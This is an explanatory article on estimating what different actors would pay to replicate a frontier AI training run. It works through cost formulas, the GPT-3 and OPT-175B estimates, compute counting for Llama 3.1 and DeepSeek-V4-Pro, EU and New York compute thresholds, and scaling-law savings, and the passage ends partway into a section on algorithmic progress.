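# Estimating the cost of replicating a frontier AI training run across different actors

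## What a training run is and how its cost is counted

Replicating a frontier AI training run means training a new model until it performs about as well as one of the most capable existing models. The cost depends on the actor, meaning the organisation or group making the attempt. A leading lab, a startup, a university and a state agency can differ in which chips they can get, what they pay for them, how skilfully they use them, and how lucky they are. An estimate can therefore be for one actor or an average over many actors, and the two figures can differ greatly.

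Replication in this sense lets a team choose its own model design, data and settings. A team that also copies those of the original model is attempting an exact replication, which outsiders can rarely do for a frontier model because developers keep most of those details private.

### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and slightly adjusts all the parameters to reduce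 it. It repeats this process batch by batch, through trillions of tokens.

Developers train a model in stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns from a huge and varied body of data. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own design), which do many simple calculations at once. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a maths problem. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. An estimate that covers only pre-training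 therefore probably misses more of what goes into a 2026 model than it would have for a 2020 one.

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, or Q, is the total number of FLOP needed for the final run, which produces the finished model and includes post-training. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a simple way to count Q. Predicting one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

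Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software counts a multiplication and its paired addition as one operation, while chip makers' speed figures usually count them as two. Mixing the two conventions makes the cost estimate wrong by a factor of two, on top of any real uncertainty.

### The cost equation

Actors pay for chips by the hour, so the next step is to convert FLOP into GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The maker's specification gives the chip's peak speed, and F is the FLOP it would do in an hour at that speed. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization, or U, is the average share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI measured utilization on a range of neural networks, and most values were between 0.3 and 0.75.

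A GPU-hour yields F × U FLOP of training, so an uninterrupted final run takes Q ÷ (F × U) GPU-hours. Multiplying that number by P, the price per GPU-hour, gives the run's cost in dollars. One of the three methods in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies chip-hours by rental price.

Two further factors turn the cost of an ideal final run into the cost of a project. Machines crash, and sometimes a model's error shoots up instead of falling and the team has to go back or start over. The waste factor, W, is the compute actually spent on the final run, including restarts and abandoned attempts, divided by what an uninterrupted run would need. Teams also run experiments before they commit to a final run. The experiment multiplier, K, is total compute spending on the project divided by spending on the final run. Altogether:

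> project cost = K × W × Q × P ÷ (F × U)

Suppose a lab wants to train the 10²⁴ FLOP model described above on chips with a peak of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At 50% utilization, each GPU-hour yields 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run needs 500,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 chips for about three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $1 million. Restarts add 20%, raising the cost to $1.2 million, and experiments bring the project total to 2.5 times that, or $3 million. Now suppose a startup with less experience and a worse rental contract trains the same model on the same type of chip.

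| | Lab | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization (U) | 50% | 25% |
| GPU-hours without interruptions | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour (P) | $2 | $4 |
| Waste factor (W) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the final run | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Experiment multiplier (K) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Project cost | $3 million | $24 million |

The startup pays eight times as much, although none of its inputs is worse by more than a factor of two (2 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 8). This gap is the spread, which is how much the true cost differs between actors. Uncertainty is how unsure the estimator is about a quantity. Learning the startup's exact utilization would make the estimator less uncertain about its cost but would not change the eightfold spread.

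Skill affects U, K, and the part of W that good engineering could have prevented. Luck affects the rest of W, since two equally able teams can have very different numbers of hardware failures and bad restarts. Access affects P, the price an actor can get, and F, the chips it can get.

Published multipliers need some care because they differ in what they include. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. This is a 90% interval, meaning they believe there is a 90% probability that the true value lies within it. Their multiplier covers failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning as well as experiments. Using it as K and then multiplying by W for failures, or adding post-training to Q, would therefore count some compute twice.

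The equation covers only computing, not staff, data or capital. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail (GPT-3, Meta's attempt to replicate it, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, including the value of their shares. If that proportion holds elsewhere, including research staff multiplies a compute figure by 1.4 to 2. The study leaves out data purchases, buildings and loan interest. Capital matters most to an actor that cannot rent enough chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while the final run's share of that hardware's value, plus electricity, came to about $40 million.

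### Who needs the estimate, and why the original bill is not enough

The developer of a leading AI system now spends hundreds of millions of dollars on it, according to Bengio and colleagues. This figure isn't enough to estimate what another actor would pay to replicate the training run, because it depends on the developer's own chips, contracts and mistakes, and on when it trained the system. How little of this carries over can be seen with a small model.

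OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's test score with a model trained in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for about $73, according to his note reproduced in Willison (2026). The price per chip-hour had fallen from $8 to about $3, but nearly all of the saving came from cutting the number of chip-hours from 5,376 to 24, a factor of about 220. Faster chips and training methods that get more out of each chip made that reduction possible.

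The case also gives a rough check on the equation. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the open-source program behind the run, lists about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its model. Over 24 GPU-hours, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, or a little under half of an H100's peak 16-bit throughput, which is a plausible utilization. By March 2026 the time had fallen to 2.02 hours and the cost to $48, or closer to $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity that cloud companies sell cheaply and can take back at short notice.

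The $73 price covers one successful run with a finished recipe, where K and W are both 1, and excludes the tuning that produced the recipe. An actor who had to work out the recipe alone would pay more. Most of the recipe for a frontier model is secret, so an inexperienced actor trying to replicate one could conceivably pay more than the original developer did.

Would-be developers need an estimate that fits their own team and contracts, since it becomes their budget. Forecasters want to know how many actors could afford a given capability, and when. Governments are interested in the amount of computation used in training because several of them now regulate models by it. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP and that it carries systemic risk above 10²⁵, and providers must keep records of how they estimated the figure, according to WilmerHale's *European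 Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Regulators may also have to estimate the figure from outside. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers how to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

New York's legislature also included a dollar threshold in its law at first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It counted only the cost of the final run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. In the equation, this sets K to 1 and gives every developer the same P, but lets U vary. With the chips and the $2 price from the example, 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million at 50% utilization and $83 million at 60%, so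 a more skilled team could have trained the same model and fallen outside the law.

New York has since removed the dollar threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amending bill in the New York State Senate keeps only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the definition of a frontier model, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it. The change takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same definition.

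A threshold in FLOP treats all developers alike, which is an advantage over one in dollars, but it doesn't show who can cross it. If the example's factors held at a larger scale, a project at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost the lab $30 million and the startup $240 million. A regulator who knew only the lab's figure would greatly overestimate how many startups would cross the threshold.

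### Four choices to make before estimating

Before putting numbers into the equation, the estimator has to decide what counts as success, which actors to include, when they make the attempt, and whether to count failed attempts. Two estimates based on different choices can differ several-fold without either containing a mistake.

Karpathy's test of success was a score above 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations. This test is precise and easy to check, but a model can pass it and still be worse than GPT-2 at something the evaluations leave out. Choosing a test for a frontier model is harder because users care about long tasks and reliability as well as test scores. A stricter standard raises Q and every cost that depends on it.

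The average cost depends on which actors are included. The lab and the startup in the example average $13.5 million, which is not close to either one's cost. With nine labs and one startup, the average would be $5.1 million. For a forecast of what will happen, the right group is usually the actors who would plausibly attempt the replication, rather than everyone who could.

The date used for prices can change a cost estimate substantially. Karpathy's figures imply that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year for seven years. One small model can't establish that frontier models get cheaper to match at a similar rate, but if they do, a one-year error in the date distorts the estimate more than confusing the lab's utilization with the startup's. The start of training, the date New York's legislature chose, is a sensible default for prices. However, a long project may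 switch chips partway through, in which case no single date fits all of its spending.

W covers only the abandoned runs inside a project that eventually succeeds. The cost of projects that fail entirely is easy to overlook because W seems to include it. Suppose ten startups each spend $24 million and six of them produce a working model. The average cost of a successful project is $24 million, but the ten together have spent $240 million for six models, or $40 million per success. A startup setting its own budget needs the $24 million figure and its chance of failing, while a state that plans to fund all ten needs the $40 million figure to know what each working model will cost. Published costs come almost entirely from projects that worked, so anyone estimating the cost per success has to add the cost of the failed projects.

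## A first complete estimate: replicating GPT-3 in 2022

GPT-3 is the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. In a late-2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated what GPT-3 had cost to train, what Meta had paid to replicate it, and what other actors would have had to pay to do the same by May 2022. The study is the clearest published attempt to average a replication cost over actors. Its chips and prices are out of date, but it gives a number for every term of the cost equation, and a reader can recalculate most of the results by hand.

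Cottier counted a model as a replication if the team trained it from random parameters, used the same architecture as the original, and came within 2% of the original's scores on the same benchmarks. This rules out a smaller model that performs equally well. In his view, OPT-175B was the only explicit attempt that met the definition. Meta's AI lab published it in May 2022, with the same number of parameters as GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective founded to replicate GPT-3, had only reached GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and performs clearly worse than GPT-3.

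### What the original and the replication cost

Cottier's estimates for the two models, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Whole project, computing only | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

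To get from the final run to the whole project, Cottier multiplied by an experiment multiplier K of about 3, with a 90% interval of 2 to 5. He based this estimate on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. His K includes failed runs as well as experiments, so his version of the equation has no separate waste factor W.

Multiplying $12 million by 3 gives $36 million, which is less than Cottier's $49 million because the distributions are skewed. If both intervals describe lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, the project cost has a median of about $41 million and a mean of about $50 million, so Cottier's figure is evidently a mean. For OPT-175B, the final run's cost is much less uncertain, and the mean and median are both about $6 million.

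These totals cover only computing. For an average project of this kind, Rethink Priorities estimated that labour cost $1.7 million and computing 16 times as much, with an interval of 3 to 81 for that ratio. Collecting the raw training data for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000. The labour figure includes salaries but excludes benefits, equity and hiring costs, which is one reason it looks so small compared with the 29–49% share that Cottier and colleagues later attributed to research staff.

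### Why the replication was seven times cheaper

Both teams trained a 175-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, each run required roughly 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The saving therefore has to come from the chips, their price, or how well the teams used them.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Meta used the newer A100, with a peak of 312 trillion. Google Cloud rented out both at similar prices in 2022, so a dollar spent on A100s bought about 2.5 times as much peak computation.

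Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient, because it also has more than twice the memory (80 gigabytes against 32), so a team needs fewer of them to hold the model. But needing fewer chips doesn't necessarily lower the cost, because twice as many chips can do the same work in half the time, for the same number of GPU-hours. The extra chips only cost more if they spend more of their time passing data to each other, and that already shows up as lower utilization.

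Reported utilization was about 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B. Faster chips contribute a factor of 2.5 and better utilization a factor of 2.2, for a combined factor of 5.6. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for differences in price and error in the estimates.

Meta's team could also build on what others had published. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes how the team trained the model with the help of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source software for splitting a large model across many chips. OpenAI had to find GPT-3's settings for itself, whereas Meta's team kept most of the published ones, partly to reduce the risk of instability.

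### How good a yardstick OPT-175B is

Cottier used OPT-175B as his main evidence for what a replication costs, but there are problems with both the claim that the model matched GPT-3 and the $1.7 million figure.

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and its average followed GPT-3's closely once two tasks that seemed to favour one model or the other systematically were excluded. With one or a few examples in the prompt, it lagged somewhat behind GPT-3.

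Some readers of Cottier's study objected that people who had used both OPT-175B and GPT-3 found OPT-175B much worse in practice than its scores suggested. Those users may have been comparing it with the 2022 version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had changed since 2020. Cottier still replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In that case, the $1.7 million was the cost of a model that fell short of GPT-3, and a full replication by the same team would have cost more.

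The dollar figure at first seems consistent with Meta's records. From the published logbook its engineers kept during training, Cottier and colleagues took a price of $2,500 per hour and a duration of 793.5 hours, which gives a total of $1.98 million, inside the 2022 interval. Their own newer methods matched that total less closely, giving $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from the purchase price of the hardware.

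However, 793.5 hours is only 33 days, and according to *OPT 175B*, a page of technical notes on the run, training lasted between 56 and 63 days. The same page says training required 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,024 chips running at the reported 147 trillion FLOP per second each would complete in 793.5 hours. So the logbook's duration looks like the time the run would have taken if nothing had gone wrong.

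Hardware failures forced the team to restart the real run by hand at least 35 times. If Meta paid for the chips throughout, the final run cost $3.4–3.8 million at the logbook's price, about twice Cottier's estimate and well above the top of his interval.

The notes also cast some doubt on the 47% utilization. The 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP is more than a third higher than the 3.14 × 10²³ that the model's size implies, probably because the training software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. Excluding this repeated work, utilization was about 34%. If OpenAI's 21% also excludes repeated work, Meta's utilization was 1.6 times OpenAI's rather than 2.2 times, and price accounts for more of the sevenfold saving.

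The GPT-3 figures have a different weakness in that they depend on rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit. A developer that owns its chips or has a special agreement pays less. Weeks later, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier treated rental prices as an upper bound and based his estimates instead on the purchase price of the chips, spread over two years of use. By that method, the most expensive final run among 124 AI systems published from 2009 to 2022 cost $3.27 million.

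Cottier and colleagues later estimated the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at about $4 million. Cottier's 2022 estimate was $49 million, with an interval starting at $15 million. Most of the difference arises because the 2022 estimate used rental prices. That makes it the better guide for an actor who has to rent, but a poor guide to what the computing cost OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the chips. The 2022 interval covers uncertainty about the inputs to a rental estimate, but not the choice to use rental prices.

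Cottier says on the cover sheet of his database of models that it is a work in progress, incomplete, and not always based on the most reliable sources.

### The average actor

In an appendix, Cottier estimated that the final run would cost $2.6 million (90% interval $1.4–5.3 million) on average across actors who differ in talent, luck and access to hardware. The estimate assumes that the actor succeeds by May 2022 and uses as much compute as OpenAI did, although by then newer research on how to balance model size and data had cut the compute required to about a third. He left the figure in the appendix because he thought the costs of specific models were more useful.

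One of the average's two inputs is the $1.7 million for OPT-175B, which he chose as the most recent and most similar case. He excluded the $12 million for GPT-3 because nobody in 2022 would have needed to train on V100s.

The other input is a range from $0.5 million to $8.1 million, meant to cover a wider variety of actors. The calculation starts from the price of computation. Google Cloud rented an A100 for $2.934 per hour on demand (with no commitment to keep renting). At peak speed, the chip does about 1,123 petaflop in an hour, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the price is $0.0026 per petaflop. GPT-3 needed 3.14 × 10⁸ petaflop, so an actor with perfect utilization and no interruptions would pay about $0.82 million at the on-demand price.

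No actor gets perfect utilization, but some get much better prices. Cottier's low end is a team that reaches 50% utilization on its own hardware, at an assumed 30% of the rental price, and finishes in one uninterrupted run:

> $0.82 million × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = $0.49 million

His high end is a team that reaches 20% utilization, pays the full rental price, and loses half of its compute when it has to go back to earlier saved versions of the model:

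> $0.82 million × 2 ÷ 0.2 = $8.2 million

The small differences from his published figures are due to rounding.

The top of the range is about 16 times the bottom. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so we can measure each factor's contribution as a share of the total logarithm. For example, the hardware price varies by a factor of 3.3, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.52, or 43% of the total of 1.22.

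| | Low end | High end | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid, relative to on-demand rental | 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 0.52 | 43% |
| Utilization (U) | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Waste factor (W) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 25% |

So the largest part of the range comes from access to cheap hardware. This result depends on the endpoints, though, and it was a simplifying assumption that owned hardware costs 30% of the rental price. If it cost 50% instead, the whole range would shrink to a factor of 10 and utilization would become the largest contributor, at 40%.

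The high-end waste factor of 2 also looks less extreme when compared with Meta's run, which lasted 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as an ideal one. Meta was an experienced developer, and a team with little experience could plausibly do worse.

A plain average of the two inputs gives about $2.4 million, with an interval of roughly $1.2–5 million. This is close to Cottier's result, so he seems to have given the inputs similar weight. The OPT-175B figure therefore strongly affects the average. If the run really cost Meta $3.4 million or more, the average rises above $3 million.

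### What a more talented team saves

Cottier also asked how far money can make up for a lack of talent. For this he used the cost of the whole project. He wrote D for the price that an actor pays as a fraction of the on-demand price, so a 37% discount makes D equal to 0.63. With Q in petaflop, his equation is:

> project cost = K × Q × D × $0.0026 ÷ U

This is the general cost equation with W folded into K. For GPT-3, Q × $0.0026 is again $0.82 million, whoever the actor is. Cottier combined the three terms that do depend on the actor into what he called the talent factor:

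> talent factor = U ÷ (K × D)
>
> project cost = $0.82 million ÷ talent factor

An actor has a higher talent factor if it uses its chips more efficiently, needs fewer experiments, has fewer failed runs, or pays less for hardware. The formula can also be used to find the talent factor an actor needs on a given budget. Cottier did this for three budgets and gave an example of an actor that could replicate GPT-3 on each.

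| Budget | Talent factor needed | Example | Talent factor reached | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 | 0.83 | A leading AI lab |
| $3 million | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 | 0.29 | A startup with $10 million in capital and four engineers with a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 0.082 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 | 0.095 | Four people with two years' experience between them |

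Experience here means full-time work on training language models with at least a billion parameters. The $10 million team rents its chips with a one-year commitment, while the startup has to own them or commit to three years.

Cottier's main conclusion from this was that only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million (90% interval $0.5–5 million). Four people with two years of collective experience could have done it with about $10 million ($3–30 million). He was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI were among the top labs, but claimed only more than 10% confidence for Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Baidu.

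The name "talent factor" is slightly misleading, because one of its components, D, measures access to hardware. Between the $1 million and $10 million examples, the talent factor falls by a factor of almost nine. On a log scale, K accounts for 42% of that fall, U for 24% and D for 34%, so about a third of the apparent difference in talent is a difference in the price paid for hardware.

Cottier included D because the most talented teams tend to work at large labs, which own data centres. This is probably true on average, but OPT-175B may be an exception. The logbook's figure of $2,500 per hour comes to about $2.44 per chip, only 17% less than Google Cloud's on-demand price. If Meta paid that, its D was about 0.83, worse than that of the four people in the $10 million example, even though Meta is one of the world's richest technology companies.

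The reverse can also happen when a sponsor gives chips to a team that could never afford them. For instance, French state agencies provided computing worth about $3 million for BLOOM, another model of GPT-3's size. It seems better to estimate D separately for each actor than to infer it from the team's skill.

Cottier was 70% confident that his conclusions were broadly right, to within a factor of two for the budgets and talent required. He chose example values that seemed roughly sensible, without fitting them to data. He also admitted that utilization does not rise in proportion to experience, and that the model leaves out how hard it is to set up different kinds of organisation. The model also omits calendar time and the many extra hours of work that an inexperienced team would probably need.

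EleutherAI's experience suggests that $10 million may be too high for a small but capable group. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, using chips a cloud company provided for free. They reached about 38% utilization, and the final run took two thirds of the project's compute, so K was only 1.5. With those values and a one-year rental discount, Cottier's formula puts the cost of replicating GPT-3 at about $2 million, the same as for a leading lab.

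That is surely too optimistic in turn. EleutherAI had already trained several smaller models, and one of its leading members thought the group had probably been a bit lucky. GPT-NeoX-20B also took a little under a third of GPT-3's training compute, based on Cottier's figure of 9.3 × 10²² FLOP (his text wrongly says roughly three times). EleutherAI had therefore not yet shown it could be as efficient on a run of GPT-3's size.

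## How much computing the replication needs

The 2022 estimates for GPT-3 assumed that every actor would use about as much training compute as OpenAI had, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For a newer model, an estimator has to work out Q from what the developer has published, then decide whether a replicator would need that much.

### Counting operations and counting chip-hours

One method counts the operations that training requires, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token:

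> Q ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Correcting the model accounts for four of the six operations. For each layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and, separately, on its inputs. Epoch AI explains that each calculation takes about as much computing as the prediction did.

The other method starts from the hardware:

> Q ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

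Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, can be used to compare an operation count with an estimate based on hardware and training time. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the operation count at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which together perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at an assumed 40% utilization. At that rate, the run would have taken 68 days. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of such runs, so the two methods are at least consistent.

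If the developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens, counting operations is usually more accurate, because outsiders often have to guess utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. An estimator who assumes 40% when actual utilization is 20% gets twice the correct Q. The number format matters as much, because a chip's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

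When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This is why the usual advice is to treat Q as uncertain by a factor of two.

But the gap can be much larger. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines for developers, estimates Q for eight small models. For one with a billion parameters, it multiplies 370,000 hours on H100s by the chip's peak speed and an assumed 50% utilization, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the six-FLOP rule, the model would have had to train on 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the list. An estimator who used only one method would miss this discrepancy. Either utilization was far below 50%, or many of the hours went to something other than ordinary training, such as running a larger model to teach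 the small one.

For models whose developers publish little, an uncertainty range of a factor of two is far too narrow. Epoch AI uses 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for those that need a significant guess, and about 31 for those, such as GPT-4, where nearly everything is a guess. In such cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores, based on how much compute models with published figures needed to score as well. This is close to what a replicator wants to know, though it doesn't reveal much about the original developer's methods.

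### Mixture-of-experts models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. Each layer of such a mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The six-FLOP rule applies only to the active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the necessary figures for its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each layer has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, of which the router picks six. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so:

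> Q ≈ 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times too high. The inactive parameters still take up memory, so the model needs more chips. That lowers utilization but leaves Q unchanged.

### What the formula leaves out

The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk. Even small omissions could therefore matter here.

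The six-FLOP rule omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones in the same text. Longer texts require more of these comparisons. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. According to Erben and colleagues, a detailed count that includes attention comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the simple rule gives. They recommend the simple rule in most cases, but a detailed count if most of the training uses texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

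DeepSeek started with texts of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. It also designed the model to compress the earlier text and attend to only part of it, which greatly reduces the computing that long texts need. If attention still added as much as it did for Llama, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total would be just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

The computing used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model has to generate many answers before training can reward the good ones. Generating each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and the 33 trillion tokens don't include any of these. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, first on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

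Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods then made post-training much more worthwhile, and Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Growth that fast can't last long, but it makes the old 1% a poor guide to a 2026 model. It is safer to give post-training its own term, with a wide range, than to assume that the factor of two covers it.

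The compute a developer reports to a regulator may also differ from the compute a replicator needs. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that uses a model to generate private training data must count the compute for all of that data, including any it discards, but need not count the compute for training models that serve only as teachers for the final one. A replicator following DeepSeek's recipe would have to train the specialist teachers, so a cost estimate should include their compute in Q.

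The Commission also excludes calculations that the software repeats to save memory, as OPT-175B's software probably did. This work costs money, and an estimator can include it either by raising Q or by lowering utilization, but doing both counts it twice.

### Matching GPT-3 with a better balance of size and data

An exact replication of DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs as much computing as the original, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus post-training, whenever it takes place. A replication that only has to match the original's performance can use less if the team knows a more efficient way to train.

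GPT-3 is the standard example. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the law is:

> L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

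The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the law gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The data term is four times the model-size term, so OpenAI could have reached the same loss with a much smaller model and more text. Of the combinations that keep the loss at 2.00, the one with the smallest N × D needs the least compute. It has about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, for which the law gives 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17. Training that model takes about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

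Later work suggests that the saving is smaller. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from a chart in the Hoffmann paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published numbers fitted those points poorly and disagreed with the paper's other two methods of finding the best balance. Their version is:

> L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

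Repeating the calculation with this formula gives a predicted loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and a different cheapest model:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Cheapest match, original formula | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 78 | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Cheapest match, corrected formula | 41 billion | 780 billion | 19 | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

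The corrected formula cuts the compute by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3. It is more believable because Hoffmann and colleagues trained their Chinchilla model on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the corrected formula's 19 and far from the original's 78. The original formula probably underestimates what GPT-3 would have cost in 2022 by almost half.

Neither formula applies directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because both describe models in which every parameter is active. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens per active parameter, which looks like far too many, or 21 per total parameter, which looks about right. The formulas don't show which ratio is relevant.

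### Why the same loss may not mean the same ability

A predicted loss of 2.00 is an estimate of how well a model would predict DeepMind's collection of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different collection, so the number isn't a measurement of GPT-3. Better or worse data could also change the result, even if N and D stayed the same.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A 15-billion-parameter model has less room to store facts than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but it could match GPT-3's loss by predicting other kinds of text better. It would still answer fewer factual questions correctly.

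DeepSeek's two V4 models show how differently abilities can respond to size and compute. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what the Pro model took. *DeepSeek-V4* gives these scores for the two models before post-training:

| Test | What it covers | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 86.9 | 87.5 |
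| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | Facts recalled from memory | 33.9 | 62.6 |

A team could nearly match the Pro model on the first two tests with a quarter of the compute. On the factual tests, the smaller model scores just over half as high as the Pro model. Part of this contrast may be because the first two tests are too easy to separate strong models. Even so, the choice of test could change Q by a factor of four, which is more than the usual uncertainty in counting it.

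### How algorithmic progress lowers the requirement

The better balance of size and data is one example of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute required halves every h months, a replicator who starts t months after the original developer needs:

> Q(t) = Q × 2^(−t ÷ h)

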